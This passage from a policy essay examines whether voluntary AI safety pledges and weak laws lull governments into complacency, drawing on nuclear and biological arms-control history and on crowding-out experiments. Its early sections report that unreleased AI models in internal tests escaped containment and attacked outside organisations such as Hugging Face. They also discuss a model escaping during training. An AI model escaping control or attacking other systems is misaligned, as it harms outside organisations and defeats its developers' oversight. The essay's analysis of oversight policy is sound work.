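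Other promises became stronger after the incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that began work inside the company in November. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and cannot veto their reports.

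The evidence is mixed on whether governments relaxed after companies made safety pledges. Biden still issued his executive order on AI three months after companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, although Trump revoked the order in 2025. California then passed a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is roughly what Hubinger and Christiano had hoped for. But the law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain, so a developer's duties depend largely on what it chooses to promise.

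The accord of 29 September 2026 fits the critics' prediction better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document at the White House that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as mission accomplished, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

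Sacks already opposed strict rules, so the accord may have given him an argument without changing his mind. The accord also did not rule out legislation. It refers vaguely to future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. An official who wanted binding rules in August and thought them unnecessary in October would be better evidence of false reassurance. Experiments on voluntary rules can be used to test for that change directly.

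The danger may be greater inside the companies. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised safety concerns months before the company's models attacked other organisations, and that its leaders had dismissed those concerns. By then OpenAI had had a safety framework for more than two years. The framework may have made executives too confident, but commercial pressure could also explain why they dismissed the concerns.

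### Laws that cover part of the problem

A weak law can do more harm than a weak promise if it blocks stronger laws. A draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, two of the draft's supporters helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with a national standard.

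Whether that would be an improvement depends on which state laws it displaced. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the law. That would guard against one form of complacency, since a developer could not treat compliance as proof that it had been careful enough.

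The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover that testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and running in an internal test. If the exemption covers such cases, a developer could train a dangerous system and experiment with it for months before most of the developer's duties began.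 Those duties might still begin early enough to address misuse by customers, but they would begin too late for a model that escapes during training.

There are reasonable arguments on the other side. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the attack reached a real company's systems, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training compute, which can happen before its release. The code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for companies to manage the most serious risks throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which is voluntary.

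The Act has so far made European officials look harder at internal testing, which is the opposite of what the complacency argument predicts. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. But the companies had already disclosed the escapes themselves, so the investigations won't show whether the Commission could have discovered an escape that a company hadn't disclosed.

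## What nuclear and biological weapons control shows about delay, cheating and complacency

Governments have tried to contain nuclear and biological weapons for more than half a century, long enough to ask whether each control worked, how much delay it caused, and whether the people who relied on it became complacent.

### The nuclear powers that never appeared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the possibility of as many as 25 in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

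| Year | Number Kennedy feared | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | No forecast | 9 |

These totals include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. They also include India from 1975, the year after it exploded its first device. Pakistan and North Korea came later. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them.

Kennedy had a reason to choose alarming numbers. In a speech that June, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) reprints, he argued for a nuclear test ban treaty partly because it would help governments deal with the further spread of the weapons. But his officials were worried too. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought West Germany and as many as seven other countries (China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel) could soon go nuclear.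 Four of the eight built a bomb, and the rest could have but didn't.

Controls have limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons much better than the size of their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear powers had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that the number in military stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 in a year. Other countries' restraint may also be weakening. Researchers at the same institute told DW that more governments are again looking to nuclear weapons for their defence, and cited Finland and Sweden as countries whose policies have changed drastically since 2022.

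### Why later bomb projects took longer

In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared seventeen projects in which a country's top political leaders had firmly decided to build a nuclear bomb. He found that the early projects did far better than the later ones.

| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Average time to a bomb, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
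| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Six of the later projects failed, and Hymans left Iran's outcome open. The averages leave out every country that never succeeded, so they understate the slowdown. The 17-year figure also comes from only three successes, so it could easily have been several years higher or lower.

The infeasibility argument implies the reverse. By 1970 scientists had published much of the physics, and smugglers later sold some of the most sensitive equipment. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans uses the term "proliferation determinism" for the belief that the bomb has become fairly easy to get and that its spread is therefore inevitable. Officials who held this belief kept misjudging when countries would get the bomb. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s had Iran getting a bomb by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010,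 then 2015.

Hymans gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty only part of the credit for the slowdown. He thinks that it closed the easiest routes to a bomb, but that its inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s, some 20 years after the slowdown began. His main explanation is bad management. The early projects mostly left scientists in charge of their own work, even under Stalin, but dictators ran many of the later ones through threats and favours.

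Iraq is Hymans's clearest case. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the programme, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long a first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years, but he was afraid to say so and answered one. He was given 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and about $1 billion, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium. Poverty can't explain failures like this one, because the countries that failed had been richer on average at the start than those that succeeded, as Hymans finds in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. China was very poor and still exploded a bomb after nine years, under a general who liked to say he was the experts' servant.

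This probably gives the controls too little credit, because controls and bad management each make the other more damaging. A country that can openly order a new rotor can recover from a foolish deadline. Iraq had to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers who exploited it, partly because export controls left it few alternatives. Still, if Hymans is even half right, the ten-year difference between the two averages is closer to an upper limit on the delay that controls caused than to the delay itself.

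Hymans's evidence on military force matters for treaty designs that allow bombing data centres as a last resort. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam turned vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project, and scientists angered by the attack worked on it eagerly. But Hymans thinks an Israeli raid in 2007 set back Syria's programme, so he calls the record mixed.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

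The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has ever withdrawn, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

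The Non-Proliferation Treaty has an impressive record, but the countries that most wanted a bomb could stay out. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its weapons. North Korea separated plutonium while a member, left in 2003 and tested a device in 2006.

Simple comparisons between members and non-members therefore mislead. Suppose that 10 out of 100 countries want a bomb and the treaty has no effect on anyone. Eight of those 10 stay outside the treaty, as do 12 others for different reasons, and the remaining 80 countries join. Then 40 per cent of the outsiders pursue a bomb but only 2.5 per cent of the members do, so the treaty appears to have cut the rate sixteenfold.

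CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how researchers have tried to address this problem. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu then estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, and compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

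A sixfold difference between similar countries is good evidence that the treaty had an effect, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was, because a government that secretly wants a bomb hides the facts a researcher would need to match it with a similar country. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

Superpower pressure also limited the number of nuclear states. In Cameron's account, the United States and the Soviet Union both feared that new nuclear states would weaken their hold on world affairs, so they worked together to prevent the spread even while preparing to fight each other. West Germany accepted remaining without nuclear weapons partly because the United States agreed to keep a large force there more or less permanently. The United States also kept improving its own nuclear weapons, which reassured allies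 that they didn't need theirs. A good many countries therefore gave up the bomb in exchange for protection. Countries that gave up frontier AI would presumably want something in return too, and it is not clear what could reassure them as American troops reassured West Germany.

The nuclear record also gives a very rough estimate of how often countries defect, which is *p* in the earlier calculation. Hymans cites, but doubts, a common belief that more than 40 countries could build a bomb within a few years. If 40 countries had been able to do so throughout the 42 years from 1970 to 2012, ten new projects would mean that each country had a 0.6 per cent chance of starting one in any year. Three successes would mean that each had a 0.18 per cent chance of succeeding in any year.

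| Yearly chance of defection | Chance of at least one defection among 20 actors within 5 years |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent, the earlier illustration | 87% |
| 0.6 per cent, the rate at which countries started bomb projects | 45% |
| 0.18 per cent, the rate at which they succeeded | 16% |

These rates can't be applied directly to AI, which offers larger rewards and keeps getting cheaper to develop. But they are evidence against the idea that someone always defects quickly, because for decades most governments that could have built nuclear weapons, the most powerful in existence, did not.

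The worst complacency was again over Iraq, which belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections of its declared sites while running a very large secret programme elsewhere. Neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew about that programme until the end of the Gulf War in 1991. Hymans writes that inspectors before then had behaved rather like tourists.

The shock led governments to tighten inspections and export controls, but they then overcorrected. American officials became convinced that Iraq was hiding something again, and in 2003 the United States invaded, although Iraq's programme no longer existed. The earlier false reassurance had ended once the cheating came out, and the false alarm that followed led to far more deaths.

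### The Khan network

The clearest failure of nuclear export controls was the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to a European uranium company, stole designs for its centrifuges and took them home, where he helped Pakistan get the bomb. From about 1987 he and his associates also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using traders in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia.

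In October 2003, American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. By then his network had been operating for about 16 years. Companies in several countries whose export laws were strict on paper had supplied it.

The controls plainly failed to stop Khan's sales, but the damage was smaller than it might have been because his customers couldn't do much with what they bought. Libya acquired everything in Khan's catalogue, Hymans notes, and IAEA inspectors later found much of it still in the packing crates. Iran got more out of its purchases, since its first centrifuges followed one of Khan's designs. Even so, Iran took 25 years to begin accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent, well short of the level a weapon needs.

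Libya's crates of unassembled equipment offer little reassurance about AI controls, because a stolen or downloaded model arrives already assembled. The comparison works better for a country that wants to train its own frontier model, since it would need a large team of skilled people who trust their managers.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, the decision that Joy later took as his model. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but it has no inspectors to check that they comply. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

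The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as civilian pharmaceutical facilities, alongside the army's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second in command, put the programme's total workforce at about 60,000. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In wartime, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year.

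In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

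Western governments were suspicious much earlier. By the mid-1970s American intelligence had noticed buildings that looked like biological weapons plants. The United States publicly questioned the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk in 1980, and from 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of breaking the convention. But no government complained to the Security Council, and nobody in the West knew how big the programme was.

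The British and American governments found out about the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He reached Britain in October 1989 and described what he had worked on. The two governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991, where their hosts tried to mislead them. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and that the weapons programme had continued in breach of the convention.

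Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, yet it ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist got out and gave the West an inside account. At the 50 per cent yearly chance of detection used in the earlier breakout example, a project's chance of staying hidden that long would be about 1 in 33,000. At 5 per cent a year it would be 46 per cent, which fits this case much better. Designers of an AI treaty who count on whistleblowers should expect much less help from inside a police state than from inside a company in California. One advantage they have is that a data centre with 100,000 chips is far harder to disguise than a vaccine factory.

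Whether the convention made the West complacent, or the Soviet Union simply cheated, depends on what Western governments would have done without it. Some evidence suggests complacency. In 1979, the year of the outbreak, Britain transferred its military microbiology laboratory at Porton Down to a civilian health body. When the United States went to war in 1991 with Iraq, which had anthrax weapons, only about 150,000 of its nearly 700,000 troops received any anthrax vaccine.

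Other explanations for the neglect are at least as good. Britain wanted to cut its defence budget. Nixon's advisers had concluded that germ weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, so American interest had faded before the convention existed. American spending on biological defence research then rose severalfold during the 1980s as suspicion of Moscow grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials believed the treaty was working. The convention probably made neglect a little easier to defend, but most of the neglect would have happened anyway.

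The convention was still a poor bargain with respect to the Soviet Union, because it caused no delay there and any preparation the West gave up for it was a pure loss. Without inspectors, honest members also had no way to prove that they were complying. Alibek assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and by his own account he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured their old sites.

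### The test ban and the fear of euphoria

The argument that arms control breeds complacency was debated most thoroughly over the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Kennedy secured in August 1963. The treaty barred the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water, but allowed them to test underground.

Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, collected the objections in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned the Senate that pacts hailed as peace too often proved to be first steps towards disaster. Another witness feared the "psychological atmosphere" the treaty had created. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that the chiefs' most serious reservations were about "a euphoria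 in the West" that would eventually reduce vigilance and willingness to pay for defence.

The chiefs made their support for the treaty conditional on four safeguards, and the Senate agreed to them: a full programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere at short notice, and better means of detecting Soviet tests. The United States carried out more than 700 underground tests after the treaty. It had carried out about 330 tests of all kinds in the 18 years before, so the yearly rate rose from about 18 to about 24.

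Cameron recounts that McNamara promoted the treaty to the Senate by saying it could increase America's nuclear superiority, because the United States was better than the Soviet Union at testing underground. He privately told the West German chancellor that the United States and West Germany should both keep expanding their forces.

None of the three countries tested in the atmosphere again after the ban, but it did little to slow their arms race. It made a first bomb harder to develop for the countries that signed it, though India, one of them, avoided this difficulty by testing underground. The ban also outlasted less formal restraint. Bunn (1990) points out in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that of the reciprocal gestures Washington and Moscow made in 1963 and 1964, only the test ban, the one they had signed and ratified, was left by 1990. This is not encouraging for AI companies' voluntary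 pauses. Ratification doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last, either. Bunn's other example of a lasting treaty, the 1972 limit on missile defences, survived Ronald Reagan's attempts to undo it, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

The same fear returned in 1972 with SALT I, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, responded to it at a White House briefing for Congress. He argued that the deepest question was "whether we can trust ourselves", rather than whether to trust the Soviets. He thought the country should be able to fund the weapons it needed to survive without deliberately keeping up tension. The doubters again won concessions in return for their support. The Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, made his support conditional on money for new submarines and bombers. The agreement did not limit warheads, and the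 number on American missiles rose by thousands over the rest of the decade.

Krepon calls all these warnings false alarms. He spent his career promoting arms control, but other evidence supports him. In *Superpower Arms Control*, Carnesale and Haass (1987) tested common beliefs about such agreements, using case studies that the US government's arms control agency had commissioned. They asked whether the agreements had lulled the United States into spending less on defence, and *Foreign Affairs* summed up their answer as "quite the contrary".

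Critics of arms control read the period differently. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021) argues that under arms control treaties the United States often failed to modernise while Moscow built up its forces. A speaker at a National Institute for Public Policy (2025) event suggested giving old agreements credit for their service and then discarding them. American defence spending fell in the early 1970s, but the end of the Vietnam War is a more obvious reason than SALT.

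The critics have a stronger case in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which set ratios between the great powers' fleets. According to Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Germany and Japan both cheated on their arms commitments in those years. The US Navy stayed below the size its treaties allowed for more than a decade. That looks like complacency, although the Depression and public opposition to involvement in foreign wars would have kept the fleet small anyway.

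The test ban is also less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because it doesn't show that people stay alert on their own. Vigilance survived because generals, weapons laboratories and their allies in the Senate wanted it, had the votes to hold up the treaty, and listed in writing what they expected in return. Biological defence had few such allies, and preparation weakened. Ordinary citizens relaxed as well. The protest movement against nuclear weapons shrank once the fallout stopped, and governments did not agree on a ban that covered underground tests until 1996.

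The work that would protect people from dangerous AI is more like biological defence. Hospitals and water companies have nobody as powerful as the Joint Chiefs to insist on it. A law that slowed frontier development could copy the Senate's method and attach money for repairing software, monitoring disease and testing models, with deadlines for finishing the work. Without such provisions, the fear of euphoria seems more reasonable for AI than it was for nuclear tests.

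### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants and years of work. Advanced chips are scarce in a somewhat similar way, but someone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them as many times as they like, which is impossible with a stolen warhead or the nuclear material in it.

Warheads also have no ordinary civilian use, so a country can give them up without its citizens losing anything they would miss. Nuclear technology does have civilian uses, but this hasn't ruined the controls, since thirty countries run nuclear power stations and only nine have nuclear weapons. But inspectors can distinguish the two uses by measuring enrichment, because most reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less and weapons usually need around 90 per cent. AI has no comparable measure, because the amount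 of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether someone is using it to repair software or to attack it.

The largest difference between bombs and AI is how quickly they become easier to build. Bomb projects took longer after 1970 because bombs were not getting much cheaper or easier to make. If the compute needed for a given level of AI ability kept falling threefold a year, it would drop about 2,200-fold in seven years, the average length of an early bomb project, and about 129-million-fold in 17 years. Nobody expects the trend to last that long, but even a much slower one would overwhelm the sort of delay that nuclear controls achieved. The problem is much smaller for policies that target the frontier.

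Hymans's explanation for the slowdown doesn't carry over well either. The Chinese companies closest behind the American leaders don't resemble Saddam's centrifuge team.

Biological weapons resemble AGI more closely than nuclear weapons do in nearly every respect. The material reproduces itself, the laboratories look like any others, the knowledge has many civilian uses, and the work keeps getting cheaper. The resemblance is discouraging for containment, because control failed worst with biological weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence about how a treaty with inspectors would have done.

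### Technologies that governments left unbuilt

Some researchers think the debate dwells too much on failures of weapons control. People forget the weapons that were never built, so inventions seem harder to stop than they really were. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's design for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima was never built. The United States worked for about 15 years on an aircraft with a nuclear engine and cancelled it in 1961. A treaty ended attempts to use the weather as a weapon, which American forces had tried in Vietnam.

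Nuclear weapons themselves belong on the list. On a broad count, between 31 and 38 countries started or seriously considered a programme, about twice Hymans's count of seventeen firm decisions. Most of those countries gave it up. Sweden was on McNamara's list and had done much of the work before it stopped.

These cases are fair counterexamples to the claim that a powerful technology always gets built, but they are less useful for working out how to stop one. In many of them, fear of the consequences had little to do with the decision. Officials ran out of money, lost a fight with another department, or found that something they already had would do the job. A country with thousands of hydrogen bombs gives up very little when it decides not to build a gigantic one. Records of abandoned projects are also patchy, and it can be hard to tell whether a government held back or had concluded that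 the technology would never work.

Restraint was easier when a project had a single owner, needed many years of spending before it was useful, and had no customers in the meantime. A president could cancel the nuclear aircraft with one decision, and no airline objected. AI has several owners in at least two rival countries, and each new model brings in money that helps pay for the next. It is hard to find a technology that governments abandoned when it was already earning its developers billions of dollars a year.

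## Experiments and surveys on whether weak measures weaken support for strong ones

Experiments can test, on a small scale, whether hearing about a weak measure reduces support for a stronger one. The history of weapons control doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because we can't observe how alert governments would have been without their treaties. Researchers tell only a random half of a group about the weak measure, then ask everyone whether they support the stronger one. They call the effect crowding out if the people who heard about the weak measure support the stronger one less. Most of these experiments concern climate policy, and very few concern AI.

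### Why a weak measure might relax people or alert them

People may relax because they think the weak measure has solved the problem. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe this as one hypothesis about companies that voluntarily adopt practices such as selling cage-free eggs. Under this hypothesis, the public sees less need for a law because the industry seems to be dealing with the problem.

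Surveys about AI offer weak evidence of the same effect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support strong regulation, but the link became statistically insignificant after accounting for how risky they thought AI was. Trust in the companies may therefore weaken support mainly by making AI seem safer. But these are correlations, and believing that AI is safe could instead lead people to trust the companies that make it.

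People may also feel they have done their part, even if they know the problem remains. In one field study, residents who responded to a campaign to save water then used more electricity. An official who has spent a year negotiating a safety pledge might similarly feel entitled to move on.

A weak measure can do harm even when nobody is fooled by it. Legislatures have time for only a few bills, and an AI accident may hold the public's attention for only a few weeks. If a weak law takes up that time, politicians who know it is weak may still have to wait for the next accident to pass a stronger one. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* reaches a related result in a formal model of companies, activists and a regulator, where the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

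These problems need different remedies. Accurate information about a weak law should help people who overrate it, but it won't give a legislature more time for the issue. A clause that makes the law expire after two years might, because legislators would have to return to it.

A weak measure could also strengthen support for a stronger one. A first law usually creates an agency, whose staff collect reports of accidents, learn where the rules fall short and ask for more powers. Companies that already follow a rule have less reason to oppose a law that also binds their competitors. People who had never thought about a danger may start to take it seriously when they see a government act on it. The weakening and strengthening effects could operate at once, so only measurement can show which is larger.

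### A green default and a carbon tax

The most detailed evidence for crowding out comes from six experiments that American behavioural scientists published in 2019. The strong measure was a carbon tax, usually $40 a ton. The weak one was a green default, under which electricity companies would put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Half could either introduce the tax or do nothing. The other half could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second.

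| Participants | What differed between the two groups | Support for the tax without the default, or before it | Support for the tax with the default, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | Whether they could choose the default | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants | The same | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online participants, told more about the tax's cost to consumers | The same | 46% | 38% |
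| 402 online participants, told more about the tax's cost to consumers | The same | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online participants | Whether they decided on the tax or the default first | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | The same | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online participants | The same | 70% | 60% |

Support fell every time, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Three of the falls, including the two smallest, were not statistically significant on their own, but the combined result was. The researchers also checked whether support fell just because people dislike choosing two policies at once. When they replaced the green default with a default pension plan, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 per cent. A default pension plan did reduce support for a larger social security programme, by about as much as the green default reduced support for the tax.

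The policy school's graduates are the most useful group for judging the lulling argument, because more than half of the 641 who took part said they had held a job in which they influenced public policy. Despite their training, the graduates showed significant crowding out for both the carbon tax and social security. But they answered a hypothetical question by email, without colleagues, advisers or voters to persuade them otherwise.

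In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Before asking about the tax, they told some participants that the green default would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the tax was 72 per cent in this group, compared with 60 per cent among people who had considered the default without this warning. Telling people that the government could use the carbon tax to lower other taxes worked equally well. Neither message reduced support for the default, which stayed at around 80 per cent.

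The researchers think mistaken beliefs about what works only partly explain crowding out. Even people who knew that the tax was more effective were less willing to introduce it when the default was also available. The researchers suspect that people who want to avoid the cost of a tax readily choose a cheaper option, and find that harder when somebody has just told them how little it achieves.

An AI agreement could carry a similar warning, stating plainly which developers and risks it leaves out. But politicians who sign an agreement usually want credit for it. President Trump, for example, praised September's accord with AI companies instead of warning about its limits.

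In the earlier example of a restriction that delays a dangerous capability from four years to five, people end up worse prepared if their yearly effort falls by more than a fifth. When support drops from 70 to 60 per cent, it falls by about 14 per cent of its original level, and when it drops from 45 to 26 per cent, it falls by about 42 per cent. If preparation fell in proportion to support, the extra year would make up for the lost effort in the first case but not in the second. Nobody knows whether preparation follows support that closely.

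### Saving energy at home

Some researchers have studied what people do themselves rather than what governments offer them. Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) found that household action can reduce support for government action by making people think there has been enough progress. The larger measures are national ones, such as higher carbon taxes, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Werfel thinks the effect probably extends to other issues, including disease prevention and homelessness.

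*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found something similar among 1,846 New Zealand owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, some of the owners first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. This reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture. It had a weaker effect on support for biodiversity policy, as one would expect if saving energy makes people feel that they have dealt with climate change in particular.

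Other psychologists have found much less to worry about. *Moderating spillover* concludes that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can even increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, such as when people thought individuals rather than industry would bear the policy's cost. That is encouraging for AI regulation, because the direct costs of most rules being discussed would fall on a few very large companies. A long halt would be different if it deprived ordinary people of medicines or cheaper services.

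How people think about a small step also seems to affect whether it weakens support for larger ones. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews ways to avoid this problem and recommends presenting each action as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. Governments could present an AI pledge as the first stage of a plan that already includes dates for the later stages. MIRI's researchers proposed a similarly gradual route to their treaty.

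### Voluntary rules for an industry

Company pledges on AI are more like voluntary environmental programmes than household recycling. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether such programmes reduce demand for laws among voters, activists and government officials. According to Malhotra, companies might go further than the law requires to signal to politicians and activists that stricter rules are unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019).

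The experiments covered six issues, including bluefin tuna, whose numbers had fallen very low. Participants first said whether the government should ban its sale. They then answered again after imagining that every tuna company had voluntarily agreed to stop fishing in either 40 or 20 per cent of the waters where the fish live, or that only half of the companies had agreed.

The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition asking Congress to act on climate change. The researchers measured support for regulation on a scale from 0 to 100. Each activist considered three issues, so the table gives the range of average effects across the first, second and third issues.

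| Voluntary programme | Change in support among Audubon supporters | Change in support among petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| Every company takes a large step | Down 20 to 21 points | Down 17 to 19 points |
| Every company takes a small step | Down 13 to 16 points | Down 10 to 13 points |
| Half of the companies take a large step | Down 2 to 3 points | Down 1 point |
| Half of the companies take a small step | Down 1 to 3 points | Almost no change |

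Whether the whole industry took part mattered much more than how much the companies promised. Half-hearted participation lowered support slightly more when people hadn't yet compared it with a promise from the whole industry. Among Audubon supporters considering their first scenario on their first issue, the drop was 6 to 8 points.

Some of this is reasonable, because tuna need a ban less if every company really does stay out of 40 per cent of their waters. Participants were told to suppose that companies would keep their promises, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would trust a promise that might be broken. It is evidence that people see voluntary action as a substitute for law, but it doesn't show that they are foolish to see it that way.

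The small steps are harder to defend. For cars, the small step was a promise that every new model would get at least 40 miles per gallon by 2020, which the researchers considered similar to the existing standard. The proposed law would have required 60. Averaged over the six issues, a small step by a whole industry reduced support for the proposed law by well over half as much as a large step did, so companies can apparently get much of the political benefit of serious self-restraint while doing far less.

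Joint restraint by AI companies is more useful than restraint by a single company, but joint promises also weakened support for regulation the most in these experiments. The September accord, which six large American companies signed, resembles a small step by nearly the whole industry if one ignores China.

Malhotra and colleagues also surveyed American officials, which makes their work unusually relevant to the lulling argument. They emailed about 10,000 officials in 2015 and another 10,000 in 2016, and received 923 and 608 completed surveys. Modest voluntary programmes made officials, like voters and activists, less likely to want strict regulation. In the first survey, the effects were similar for local, state and federal officials.

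Most of the officials held local posts. Only 11 per cent of those in the first survey, about 100 people, worked at the federal level, which is too few for a precise estimate. More than nine in ten of the officials contacted didn't complete the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that only ordinary voters, who know little about policy, are open to this kind of reassurance.

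Even if a weak measure reduces support for a strong one, it does net harm only if the lost support outweighs the measure's own benefit. Suppose a strong law would cut a danger by half and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, while a voluntary programme would cut the danger by 5 per cent if the law failed and add nothing if it passed. The programme would then do more harm than good only if it reduced the law's chance of passing below about 22 per cent. If the programme were weaker, or companies didn't follow it, a smaller reduction would be enough. If it achieved nothing, any reduction would make matters worse.

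### Learning about solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering lets researchers test the same fear with a technology instead of a policy. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles sprayed high into the atmosphere. Critics have long worried that even research on it would make people less willing to cut emissions, because they would think they had an alternative.

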